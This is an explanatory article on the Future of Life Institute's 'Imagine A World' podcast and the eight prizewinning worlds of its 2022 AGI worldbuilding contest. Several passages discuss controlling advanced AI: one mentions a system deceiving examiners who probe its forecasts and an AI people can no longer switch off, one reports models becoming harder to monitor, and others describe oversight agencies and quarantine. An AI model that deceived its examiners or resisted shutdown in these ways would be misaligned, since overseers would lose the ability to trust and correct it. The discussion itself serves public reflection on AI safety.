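# "Imagine A World": the Future of Life Institute's podcast on the winners of its worldbuilding contest

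## The 2022 contest: its rules, its judging and its winners

"Imagine A World" is an eight-episode podcast that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, released in September and October 2023. Its host, Guillaume Riesen, talks with prizewinners from FLI's 2022 contest for hopeful pictures of the year 2045. Entrants had to describe a good world in which machines had matched humans at every task for at least five years.

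The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tries to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies and to promote uses of them that benefit life on Earth. In the show notes to its podcast *Imagine A World* (2023), FLI says it works on artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology through policy advocacy, grants and public education. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, co-founded FLI in 2014 and is now its executive director, according to his Silicon Flatirons biography, *Anthony Aguirre*. He and Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, explained the plan for it in the FLI podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022).

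Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed, consistent fictional world, with its own history, politics and technology, where stories can take place. Aguirre's example was Star Wars, where ships travel faster than light without much trouble but robots have not advanced beyond human level. A viewer would be surprised to see something from Star Trek there. Novelists build worlds informally, and Hollywood employs people to do it. FLI wanted entrants to apply worldbuilding to a possible future of the real world, and it calls each entry a worldbuild.

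Yelizarova defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as good as a human at every task. FLI's notes to one 2023 episode used a slightly stricter definition, AI more capable than a human at all tasks. FLI explained in its *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) that it wanted hopeful futures because the media mostly supply dystopias and nobody can steer technology towards a good outcome without first imagining one.

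In 2019 FLI gathered 40 or 50 people at the Augmented Intelligence Summit, where they wrote stories and played the parts of people living in an invented future, under ground rules much like the contest's. Aguirre said that one idea from the summit had already led to two published papers. The idea was to give AI assistants a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in the user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer must.

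### The ground rules

Each world had to satisfy seven conditions, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum:

1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
4. The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players.
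6. Problems remain, but no major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
7. The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects look good.

Yelizarova said the contest was set in 2045 because that year is close. Most people alive in 2022 could expect to see it, and much of their world would still exist. An entrant writing about a more distant future could reinvent almost everything, but FLI wanted people to work out how humanity gets past difficulties it can already foresee. She left open the possibility of a later contest set further in the future.

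The political rules kept attention on AI. Aguirre described AI as the one great change from the present and said FLI had tried to keep other things close to their current state. He could imagine a single world government, or a world split into many small powers, but the rules excluded both "just to ground ourselves a little bit". He called the ban on catastrophes partly conservative and partly optimistic. On the last rule, he said that dystopias in fiction usually begin as somebody's attempt at utopia, and that writers are so used to this pattern that a good world presented without irony takes some adjustment.

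Rules 2 and 4 are in tension, as Aguirre acknowledged. If machines can do intellectual as well as physical labour, most jobs can go to machines, productivity soars and inventions come directly out of AGI. Yet the distribution of power in 2045 still has to resemble that of 2022. He left it to the entrants to explain how people had kept control of AGI, and which institutions and events had made that possible. In a note added to the launch post on 21 January 2022, FLI likewise explained that the rules were assumptions, meant to direct effort towards how the world might avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes as AGI arrives. FLI kept the rules even though some readers doubted that any plausible world could meet all seven.

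### What an entry contained

The first of an entry's four parts was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point for each year. FLI accepted timelines that covered only 10 to 22 years, but at a disadvantage, and disqualified shorter ones.

One entrant, who blogs as dw2, published a complete timeline a month after the deadline. In *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), AGI gains general recognition in 2036, when the last prominent sceptic, a philosophy professor, concedes. The share of working-age Americans who neither have a job nor want one rises from 38% in 2024 to 58% in 2033 and 96% in 2040. These figures are more informative about daily life in that world than most of the inventions are. The timeline also shows how far an entrant might stretch the rule against major wars, since North and South Korea fire small numbers of missiles at each other in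 2027 and a destructive cyber battle over Taiwan follows in 2028.

The second part was two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in somebody's life in 2045. They could follow the same person or two different people, anywhere in the world. Aguirre thought this kind of detail makes writers consider questions that abstract forecasters skip. A writer who puts a character in a self-driving car, for example, has to decide who owns it, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on the people inside.

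Then came written answers to set prompts, with a limit of 250 words each. FLI listed fourteen in the launch post and allowed 500 words for one of them, on who holds national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China. The first three dealt with AI directly:

- Given the dangers of very powerful AI, how has this world kept AGI safe and under control so far?
- Does one AI system far outclass the others, are there a few such systems, or do many comparable ones exist?
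- How has this world avoided AI arms races and wars?

The answers in *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) give an idea of what entrants could say in 250 words. Safety in that world comes from published principles for developing risky technologies, and even ideological enemies meet regularly to review those principles. In the answer to the second prompt, many AIs coexist because a rule in every advanced system forbids it to seize another's resources. By the 2040s, the AIs have traded services for so long that people simply call them "the AGI". Arms races end after the near-wars of the 2020s, when states agree to let independent narrow AIs, systems built for one task, watch for weapons of mass destruction. The answers name mechanisms but have little room to show that any of them would work.

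Entrants disagreed widely about how many AGIs there would be. In Rebecca Rapple's world, a single AGI called TAI has a direct link to nearly every human brain. Julian Dreiman imagined three, one each for China, Europe and the United States, reasoning that nobody else would have the money, computing power and government support. A team from Nairobi imagined more than a thousand. All three entries reached the final.

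The other prompts covered wealth inequality, a major problem that AI had solved, a new social institution, a new technology other than AI, the governance of emerging technologies, a transformed sector of the entrant's choice, the life expectancy of the richest 1% and poorest 20%, human rights in the US and in a second country, and how people find fulfilment. Entrants seem to have received the prompts as thirteen questions. dw2 answered thirteen, with both human-rights prompts under one number, and The Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation that entered the contest, also counted thirteen.

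The last part was an original piece in a medium other than text, such as a picture, a video or music. Entrants had to make it after the contest opened on 1 January 2022, and anything with a running time could last at most five minutes. FLI asked for all four parts to fit together. For instance, a story might feature an institution from one of the answers.

### The prizes

FLI announced eighteen ranked prizes and up to five more that the judges could give for anything they particularly liked, such as a good film in an otherwise losing entry. To encourage teams, it also promised larger prizes for larger groups. Aguirre gave the example of a team of five, which would receive double. A first prize of $20,000 would become $40,000, giving each member $8,000 instead of $4,000.

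| Prize | Number | Basic amount | Basic total | Total if teams of five won everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Judges' discretion | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 | up to $20,000 |
| All prizes | up to 23 | | up to $70,000 | up to $140,000 |

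Two figures for the total prize money circulated in 2022. An IEEE Spectrum article, *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), gave it as up to $140,000, which is exactly twice the basic maximum and so is explained by the doubling for teams. FLI's own figure of $100,000 doesn't match the prize amounts, since the ranked prizes alone total $60,000 if none is doubled and $120,000 if all are. FLI also presented the figure inconsistently, as a minimum in the launch post ("$100,000+") and as a maximum on the official contest page, the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* ("up to $100,000"). It was probably a round estimate for a mixture of solo and team winners.

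### From 144 entries to the winners

Entries closed on 15 April 2022. The Millennium Project (2022) reported that the contest drew about 500 registrations but only 144 groups finished. FLI counts 352 people from 44 countries in those teams. In May the judges chose 20 finalists. There were 18 ranked prizes, so each finalist was almost certain to win some money.

FLI then put the finalists' worlds online and invited the public to comment. In the February interview, Yelizarova had promised that anyone could vote or give feedback, and that the judges would use the response in ranking the finalists. She did not say how much it would count. Some entrants sought support. The Millennium Project, whose entry went on to share fourth place, told its readers how to find the entry's feedback button.

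Jackson Wagner, another finalist, wrote a guide for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. He recommended four worlds, one of them his own, and briefly praised two more. All six, including the overall winner, were among the eight that FLI later featured in the podcast. Perhaps his taste matched the judges'. His post may also have brought those worlds extra readers and kinder feedback. It is impossible to tell from the ranking alone how much each of these mattered.

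The organisers planned to name the winners on 15 June but moved the date to 30 June, according to *Former Hackworth Fellow Envisions the Future of AI*, a Markkula Center for Applied Ethics article about Dreiman, whose world came fourth. Jones (2022) published the list of winners a day later in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* and described a long process of screening, reviewing and judging.

FLI did not name the judges or set out a scoring scheme in its launch post, its January newsletter, the February interview or the official contest page. The launch post asked for worlds that were plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules, but left the definitions of the first two words to the contest's website. The official page comes closest to defining "plausible", saying that a world had to be believable and internally consistent but did not have to be the most probable one. Aguirre added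 that it should obey the laws of physics and use technology that could reasonably exist in 2045. By "aspirational" he meant a world that people would like to live in. Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum that this did not require perfection: "We're not trying to push utopia."

These standards are loose. A judge could reasonably find mind uploading by 2045, which the first-prize world includes, either believable or absurd, and that judgment would decide the outcome for many entries.

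The eight worlds in the podcast, with the places that FLI gave them in its 2023 show notes, were these:

| World | Team | Place |
|---|---|---|
| To Light | Mako Yass, of Auckland, New Zealand | First |
| Peace Through Prophecy | Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley | Second |
| Crossing Points | Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke and Tashi Namgyal (University of Bristol), Susan Lechelt (University of Edinburgh) and Nicol Ogston, a British civil servant | Second |
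| Core Central | Jessica Bland, John Burden, Beba Cibralic, Lara Mani, Catherine Richards, Clarissa Rios Rojas and Henry Shevlin (University of Cambridge) | Second |
| AI for the People | Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White and J.R. Harris | Third |
| Hall of Mirrors | Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith | Third |
| Computing Counsel | Mark L, Patrick B and Natalia C | Third |
| Digital Nations | Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley, all living in Kenya at the time | Not given |

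FLI encouraged people to enter in teams, but the first prize went to a man who entered alone. The other seven worlds came from groups of three to seven.

The table has three second places, but FLI had announced two. The show notes are probably not mistaken, at least about the Cambridge world. On the day of the results, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that its team had won a second prize for the world, then called "Meraki", and FLI itself describes the place as joint second. FLI had originally planned eight prizes: one first, two second and five third. It interviewed the makers of eight worlds. The simplest explanation is that the judges could not choose between three entries for second place, moved one up from third, and gave "Digital Nations" the remaining third prize. If so, the tie cost FLI an extra $8,000, before any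 increase for teams.

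## The 2023 podcast and three worlds about governing AGI

FLI released the podcast's first two episodes on 5 September 2023, more than a year after it named the contest winners, and then one each week until 17 October. The episodes run from 51 to 64 minutes, according to FLI's listing. Every title starts with "Imagine" and contains a question, such as what would happen if AI let people talk with animals.

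Riesen has a background in neuroscience and cognitive science. In the interviews on "To Light" and "Core Central", he asks how the guests came to enter the contest, how their world works, how it compares with films and novels about the future, and what they hope the work will achieve. Short narrated passages connect the parts. He is friendly but presses his guests on whose values an AI would follow. FLI attaches a notice to all eight episodes saying that the ideas are not its positions, and asks listeners whether they would want to live in each world.

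Three of the eight worlds are mainly about who governs AGI. In all three, governments pool their control of AI because something frightens them, but the teams disagree about what that would be and how much governments would have to improve before they could respond to it.

### "To Light"

Mako Yass expects AGI to arrive suddenly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on life extension, he says that science fiction is too confident that there will be a long period of roughly human-level robots. He thinks AGI far beyond human ability is fairly likely to arrive about four years after self-driving cars. He expects that at some point in training, a system will start to form its own plans and people will no longer be able to switch it off. Since people tend to get new things wrong the first time, he wants the danger exposed before anyone releases such a system.

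His plan has four steps, which he set out in an appendix to the entry once he was a finalist:

1. Researchers build tools that decode the form in which an AI stores its knowledge. They look for patterns of familiar facts. If two stored symbols share a colour and one lies above the other, they might be the sky and the sea, and each good guess makes the next one easier.
2. They find the process by which the AI answers its own internal questions, and put their questions to it there.
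3. They ask what the AI expects to happen. One of Yass's examples is whether, a hundred years after it received unmonitored internet access, anything like a human would still be walking around in an Earth-like place.
4. If the answers are alarming, they take them to world leaders, who would then be looking at evidence about an existing machine and not at an argument about a future one.

Yass calls this a Demonstration of Cataclysmic Trajectory, or "demoncatting". Riesen explains "cataclysmic" as "catastrophic", a word Yass had deliberately avoided because an enormous change could also be enormously good. He feared that leaders who learned to forbid all such changes would prevent the best futures along with the worst.

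For the same reason, he admits that the method is not a reliable test of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or humanity intend. His entry at first implied that it was, and he corrected it. A forecast with no humans in it might describe extinction or people who had chosen to take another form. A system might also deceive its examiners, and Yass did not know how to prevent that. The questions are also hard to word. He drafted one that would count humans by looking for skeletons of calcium carbonate, but human bone is mostly calcium phosphate, so the count could be near zero even today. He argues that the method still only has to work some of the time, because one clear confession would frighten governments into acting.

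In the story it does frighten them, and they form the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence (AWSAI), which every advanced AI laboratory must join and in which all the major powers take part. Virtual reality helps, because by 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in it, through a device the size of ordinary glasses, and meets people from rival organisations as easily as colleagues. Yass wondered on the podcast whether an arms race would even be possible in those conditions. He was less attached to other details, such as a convention that needs only a week of relaxed discussion to agree on how to combine everybody's preferences. He later wrote that he had never stopped laughing at that line.

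Events in 2026 bear on both the technical and political parts of Yass's bet. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This doesn't refute Yass, who wanted to decode a model's stored knowledge rather than its written reasoning. But the institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, which suggests that nobody has tools as good as his plan requires.

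Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The agreement falls far short of a compulsory alliance of all the major powers. Still, no government is publicly known to have seen the kind of evidence Yass had in mind, an AI's own forecast of human extinction, so the central claim remains untested. Before the contest, Yass saw no answer to the geopolitical problem and could only hope that companies would behave well. Afterwards he had one possible answer, but he did not promise that it would work.

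Once AWSAI succeeds, its AGI spreads across the world and takes each person's wishes into account so closely that it stops being a separate agent. Yass named it Peace. He said on the podcast that if people gave control to an AI with human interests at heart, it "hands the control right back".

The first general medicine from this success is Brightmoss, a partly living pill that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. Dove-shaped drones deliver it for free. Some people refuse it, and one community calls it Apophys, after a flesh-eating fungus. The rumour behind that name is false, and Yass expects people in his story to die because of it. He thinks a good world has to leave room for those who refuse, but that everyone else should keep trying to persuade them.

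Tempering, roughly what people now call mind uploading, comes later and moves a human mind into a tougher, more flexible form. Yass said he had no concrete idea how it would work and didn't think anyone could have one yet.

Every human also receives an equal share of humanity's future resources. Yass hoped that a fresh start and excellent financial advice for everybody might keep wealth fairly even without further redistribution, but he called the question unsettled. The equal shares also make it hard to see how the world maintains the balance of power that the ground rules required. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so they would hold about 4% of the shares, and Indians would hold about four times as much. The US, the EU and China could still formally balance one another, but it is less clear what they would have left to balance if one AGI combined the wishes of all their citizens.

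### "Peace Through Prophecy"

Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley doubted that a scare alone would be enough. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, pointed to Covid-19 as evidence that governments can receive decades of warning and still respond badly. He noted that people on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, generally planned to work around governments. They hoped to be the first to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, and then use it to stop dangerous rivals. Wagner thought this was a decent plan A, and his team's world is a plan B in which governments become competent before the crisis.

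Prediction markets play a large role. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 70 cents, the traders together put the chance at about 70%. Traders can profit from what they know, but they lose money if they bet on confidence alone.

In Wagner's America, voters still elect Congress, but Congress no longer passes laws or budgets directly. It debates which measures, such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, should go into an index of national welfare. Traders then bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index. A law with a favourable forecast passes automatically if it respects rights, is easy to understand and meets a few other conditions. This is a form of futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people should vote on goals and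 let markets choose the means.

The team also relied on liquid democracy, in which citizens can vote on an issue themselves or delegate that vote to someone they trust on the subject. A person might give her vote on hospitals to a nurse and keep her vote on schools. AI research assistants make all of this easier by analysing policies for everyone involved.

The reforms begin by accident in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Most provinces do little more than put services online, but a few let economic models adjust tax rates or combine AI with prediction markets, and these provinces prosper. Neighbouring regions and rival countries copy them to get the same growth. Each reform makes the next one easier, since a government that trusts its prediction market may also change its voting system if the market favours it. Wagner wanted small places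 to experiment as well, and his world includes charter cities, which have partial legal independence and write many of their own rules.

Speed is an obvious difficulty, and Wagner conceded that better governance might be very helpful by 2070 but not by 2030. A reader of his post raised another difficulty, citing Vaintrob's 2021 essay *Issues with Futarchy*, which advised effective altruists not to spend resources on promoting futarchy.

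Prediction markets have grown enormously since the contest, with billions of dollars traded in some weeks, but the growth has been on platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket, not in legislatures. Stephanie (2026) reported in *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* that by October 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission was monitoring the markets for fraud and insider trading. In May 2026 Goodell Ugalde argued in *How Markets Price Reality* that the markets also give traders a reason to interfere with the facts that settle their bets. His example is Emanuel Fabian, an Israeli journalist who found that his brief report on a missile strike had become central to a wager worth more than $23 million. If traders have that much money depending on one news item, the statisticians who measured social trust for Wagner's Congress would need a good deal of protection.

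None of the reforms prevents the crisis. During the 2030s, governments take over leading laboratories and rush AI into their armed forces. In 2038, military AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea react to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending a more aggressive posture. Each side's moves set off the other's, and for about a day the United States and China both believe they are being invaded. High-level talks end the episode, which people call the Flash Crash War after the 2010 stock market crash, when automated systems similarly reacted to one another. Although the AIs were not, strictly speaking, misaligned, the scare makes AI safety the first concern of leaders and the public.

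The reforms now help governments understand the problem quickly and act on it. In 2040 they sign the Delhi Accords, which merge the top laboratories into one international Alignment Project. The accords ban dangerous research elsewhere and place chip factories and supercomputers under controls modelled on those for uranium and missiles. They also cap the pace of economic growth so that no country pulls too far ahead.

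Wagner explained the superpowers' consent with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. Nobody in 2040 can tell which countries will benefit from advanced AI, so all of them prefer fair rules. This is probably the least convincing part of the story, because uncertainty encourages governments to cooperate if they believe a lead in AI would not decide the outcome, but gives them a reason to race if they believe it would.

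Inside the project, several teams pursue different safety methods and attack each other's work. The designers combine methods so that no single failure is fatal. Truly superhuman designs appear a few years after the accords. In 2045, companies and individuals can use systems with nearly human ability over the internet, while a few slightly superhuman systems work on medicine and AI safety under strict limits. The most advanced systems stay in secure laboratories.

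This world fits the ground rules better than "To Light" does. The US, the EU and China remain separate powers, and the accords explain the balance between them. For AGI to have existed for five years, some system must have reached human level by about 2040, which the story allows. A few ships sink in the Flash Crash War, according to notes on the entry by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, but it is not a major war.

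### "Core Central"

The seven Cambridge researchers built the most centralised of the three worlds and the hardest to picture. BlueDot Impact's note-taker tried to work out what a "core" was but gave up.

John Burden gave a clearer explanation, which the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published when the entry reached the final. Each core is one part of a worldwide AGI system. The main one, Core Central, oversees the rest and assigns tasks. Regional cores gather information about their area, and specialised cores run services such as health care or education. People seldom deal with the cores directly. Instead they talk to avatars, which are friendly, roughly human-looking machines that work as teachers, doctors and therapists and exchange information with the cores almost constantly.

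Core Central runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, which CSER's summary places underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. A signal through optical fibre would take about a sixth of a second to travel from there to London and back, which is very slow for a machine that thinks much faster than people do. This delay is one reason the other cores decide most things for themselves. The team took the idea from octopuses, which have a large part of their nervous system in their arms.

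AGI comes late in this history. A few earlier AI systems run out of control, governments require AI to be aligned and explainable, and countries that refuse face sanctions. Funding for alignment research rises steeply from the late 2020s. Around 2040, researchers copy the general pattern of connections in the human brain and use it as the base for a trainable system.

They also develop "intent analysis", which examines how a system plans to reach its goal as well as the goal itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on centralisation, the guests illustrate the need for it with a story by the video maker Tom Scott, in which an AI that enforces music copyright finds unlicensed songs in people's memories and deletes them. Examining only the AI's goal, which is respectable, would miss the danger in its plan. Burden and Henry Shevlin, who speak for the team, acknowledge that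 nobody knows how to do intent analysis yet.

After AGI arrives, a UN agency called the Preservation and Alignment Organisation watches for cores that drift from their purpose. Around 10,000 people work there alongside parts of the AI system. Riesen asked about a core that merely wanted to make beautiful music. The guests thought a harmless core might find another job, but they worried about how anyone could be sure that a core that had drifted from education to gardening would not drift on to murder. Core Central would probably remove it like a tumour. Awkwardly, the AI system founded the agency that checks it. The team answers that the agency only maintains alignment, which humans had to get right before the first core started.

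The guests favored a single AGI because they feared that two powerful ones, both sincerely trying to help humanity, might differ slightly in what they valued. Each would pursue its own values with superhuman ability, and a small difference could grow into a struggle with humanity caught in the middle. This argument applies mainly to AGIs that act in the world on their own initiative, and less to systems that only answer questions. The guests expected simpler AI tools to remain available from many sources.

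No one forces countries to join. A government that lets the cores into its administration can soon offer its people a visibly better life, and its neighbours then find it hard to stay out. By 2043 every government has joined. One guest said they were unsure how to feel about the power this gives the system over countries that hesitate.

At the end of the timeline, countries are about to vote on merging into a single state. The guests compared this to the European Union becoming a federation, a last and partly symbolic step after most of the practical integration is complete. They expected small nations to gain a stronger voice, traditional powers to lose rank, and dictators to lose everything. A world state could also deal better with problems such as climate change, where each country gains by leaving the effort to others. But they conceded that it could become totalitarian, and their safeguard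 was a hope that humans and AI would keep each other in check. They imagined that people could opt out of the cores' extensive data collection, but said those who opted in might receive more benefits, which would make the choice less free.

Some people in this world campaign against the merger and want weaker AI systems of their own. The guests hoped that Core Central would address the reasons for the campaign but accepted that it could not please everybody. Lara Mani, the team member who brought the group together, called unification a nice goal within an optimistic exercise and said she didn't know how realistic it was. She said the team included the local cores partly because it worried about imposing one approach on regions with very different needs.

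Aguirre read the ground rules as excluding a world government, but Riesen introduces "Core Central" as a world unified under one. His description is slightly premature because the countries have not yet voted, so the entry technically follows the rule. But a balance of power between the US, the EU and China means little when all three have run their administrations through the same AI for two years. The judges still gave the entry a second prize.

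## Five worlds about how people live with AI

The podcast's other five worlds are more about daily life than about treaties and world leaders. Their creators write about health care, shopping, friendship and art, and most expect people in 2045 to be much like people today.

### "Crossing Points"

Elaine Czech and Vanessa Hanschke speak for their team of five in the episode *What if we designed and built AI in an inclusive way?* Czech studies how well technology works for older people, including people with dementia. Hanschke, who is half German and half Indonesian, helps developers put abstract guidelines on responsible AI into practice. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the episode lists her as "Vanessa Hampshire" and her teammate Nicol Ogston as "Nicole Oxton".

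The show notes may also be wrong that this world won second place. Riesen introduces it as a third-place winner, like "Digital Nations". If he is right, there was no three-way tie for second.

AGIs are rare in this world because they need enormous computing power. Governments and large companies are their main users, and a UN consortium regulates them. The US and the EU have AGI "oracles" that predict the effects of policies. Ordinary people may watch AGIs debate philosophy on television, but the tools they use every day are simpler. A popular one, Skill Jump, learns a person's goals and suggests what to study next. It began as staff-training software, and activists took it over when the company failed. Household robots cook, clean and harvest plants in the attic. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, supports people whose jobs have disappeared.

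In one of the team's short stories, an Indonesian grandfather complains that his very advanced AI health-care tool still doesn't understand his dialect. Riesen asked whether better AI might predict and prevent such failures. Hanschke doubted it, because AI learns from data about the world as it already is. Developers sometimes ask her whether they are ethical yet, as if this were a stage they could complete, but she expects people's needs to keep changing. Czech pointed out that users often improvise, though she didn't think this excused the designers. For example, some players with visual impairments swing the hero's sword in *The Legend of Zelda* to find out what is around them, as they would use a cane.

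The team also asked who does the work that automation leaves behind. Czech cited Susan Lechelt's observation that appliances cut housework from almost 60 hours a week in the 1900s to 18 by 1975. Someone, usually a woman or a carer, still has to charge, update and repair the machines.

The fiercest opponents of technology call themselves HUMEN, for "heavily unplugged men". The most extreme live off the grid in tiny houses, and some commit acts of terrorism. Lechelt took from Jamie Bartlett's book *Radicals* the idea that such groups tend to propose bad solutions but show where society is failing people. The public comes to share one of HUMEN's complaints: digital systems monitor people when they buy necessities or use a passport, so anyone who wants privacy has to give up much of ordinary life. Migrants with no data face discrimination because nobody can look them up.

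Yet the team also gives many democracies a "trust index", loosely modelled on China's social credit system, and presents it as a success. The HUMEN's complaint seems to apply to the index too. When Riesen brought up the index, Czech talked mostly about which country's servers hold people's data.

The guests did not explain how anyone aligned the AGIs. High costs and UN rules keep most people from misusing one, but they offer little protection if the AGI itself goes wrong. One AGI decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes so that countries have less to fight over. Countries could then fight over control of that AGI, so it creates a virtual war in which they compete for shares that give them a say in how to update it. This was Ogston's idea, which Czech compared to betting on sports and Riesen to the board game Risk. The virtual war might absorb some aggression, but the guests did not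 explain why a losing country would accept the result.

### "Digital Nations"

Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande and Dexter Findley wanted to offer a less Western view of the future. Whitaker and Kamande describe their world in the episode *What if we had digital nations untethered to geography?* Rising seas drive most Tongans from their islands, and the UN recognises Tonga as a digital state, which can issue passports and run a currency without land. Other online communities then want the same status. Whitaker pictured digital nations ranging from clubs to powerful states, and people could belong to several and leave when they liked.

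Tuvalu, another Pacific country, planned to build a digital nation before the contest opened. This was one of the three aims of its Future Now Project, launched on 27 October 2021, as Simon Kofe, then Tuvalu's foreign minister, explained that November in the Devpolicy Blog's *Tuvalu’s Future Now Project* (2021). FLI's notes to the episode say that Tuvalu was the first to "go virtual", just months after the Nairobi team wrote its entry. That timing fits Kofe's announcement of a digital replica of the country at the COP27 climate summit in November 2022, seven months after the contest closed, but not the earlier plan. The team had the idea later than Tuvalu but independently, since they knew nothing of Tuvalu's plans until FLI told them.

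About 12,000 people still live in Tuvalu, and in May 2026 staff of its Digital Nation project were still visiting the outer islands to explain the plan, according to Global Voices' *Tuvalu aims to become a ‘Digital Nation’ amid rising sea levels* (2026). The plan has three parts: scans of all 124 islands and islets, a "Digital Ark" for stories, objects and skills such as canoe making, and online government services. Some critics think it concedes that the country will disappear. Two government employees who work on it reply that people who can renew a passport online have one more reason to stay. Mortreux and Aselu (2026), in *Tuvalu’s Digital Nation*, also see the project as hopeful, though they say the government has at times played along with the "sinking nation" story. In the contest entry, by contrast, Tonga becomes digital because most of its people have already left.

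In this world, systems like ChatGPT turn out to have fundamental limits, and a different kind of computer, closer to a biological brain, makes "digital persons" possible. Humans raise these sentient beings in digital nurseries. Strict control produces stunted or even suicidal digital persons, so the nurseries give them freedom to argue and make mistakes. Riesen asked what the team would think if oppression turned out to produce the best digital persons, and whether they would then raise human children that way. Whitaker said he had to be open to correction on principle, but he found the scenario hard to believe.

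Some digital persons start their own nations. In the team's video, Kamande plays one called Mama Akili, who invites people to join her nation. Whitaker stressed that Mama Akili persuades people and does not coerce them. Inequality doesn't begin to fall much until digital persons make moral discoveries. Before then, African countries grow richer through open borders and freer trade, but their populations grow even faster. Kamande knew the other pressures first-hand, since Kenyan farming depends on rain and parts of the country had been dry for about four years.

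The team prevents a runaway superintelligence by giving digital persons two psychological limits. A sudden upgrade threatens their sense of self, and thinking too fast makes them anxious. Whitaker acknowledged that the story needed something to stop an explosion in computing power. These limits would work as a safety plan only if nobody ever built a digital person who could think fast without becoming anxious.

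### "AI for the People"

Chi Rainer Bornfree, a writer with a doctorate in rhetoric, made this world with the illustrator J.R. Harris and Micah White, a co-creator of Occupy Wall Street. In the episode *What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals?*, Bornfree says the world's title expresses a worry that AI is so expensive that only companies seeking profit will shape it.

In this world, the US and the UK choose lawmakers by lot, a method called sortition that ancient Athens used and that survives in jury service. It gives power to people who would never run for office, and an occupation to some who have lost their jobs to AI. Riesen raised an objection that goes back to Plato, that governing should be left to experts, just as an army wants shipbuilders to build its ships. Bornfree answered that political questions seldom have one best answer, though shipbuilding may, and that people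 learn politics by doing it. The chosen citizens would hear from experts before voting, as senators do.

People get part of their income from Our Time, a social network. Anonymous hackers build it by taking apart the big platforms' algorithms and reassembling them to encourage empathy. Users own their data and can sell it, and for many the proceeds amount to a basic income. When Riesen asked how the company would make money, Bornfree wasn't sure and joked about cryptocurrency. The world also has Klima, a real carbon-backed currency in which Bornfree and White had invested.

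AI implants let people talk with animals. A woman hears her dog bark, blinks to select translation, and hears the meaning in English, though the translation may have a very small vocabulary. Bornfree took the idea from a report that researchers had used AI to interpret pigs' calls. Research has since gone further, though not as far as translation. In 2024, biologists reported that African elephants seem to address one another with name-like calls and that sperm whales vary their clicks systematically.

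Once people can hear what animals have to say, they stop thinking of themselves as the centre of the intelligent universe. Many become vegetarian, and the law recognises animals as persons. Riesen asked whether animals should be eligible for the lottery that picks lawmakers. Bornfree had never considered it, and decided that animals should testify but humans should keep making human laws.

Bornfree's approach to alignment also relies on the implants. Machines can survive far more heat than people can, so an AI might not care about climate change, but one that lived in human bodies would need a habitable planet. Bornfree credited Elon Musk with the basic idea. But the AIs also run on servers in orbit, and Riesen asked why they wouldn't think of those as home. Bornfree replied that they would enjoy physical sensation. That gives them a reason to keep human bodies alive, as farmers have a reason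 to keep cows alive, but a weaker reason to respect the people in those bodies. Bornfree accepted that the world would have dark parts and said humanity didn't need top marks on safe AI, only "a passing grade".

### "Hall of Mirrors"

The world in the episode *What if narrow AI fractured our shared reality?* is mostly the vision of Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bryce Hidysmith wrote the stories and music, and Matija Franklin helped decide what was too weird to include. Their world has exactly one AGI, called Siren, which DeepMind keeps under quarantine. Siren has written a few books on carefully chosen topics and composed some music. DeepMind screens everyone who hears the music and monitors them afterwards. Vassar thinks that if Siren had more than a tiny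 influence, the world would end almost immediately.

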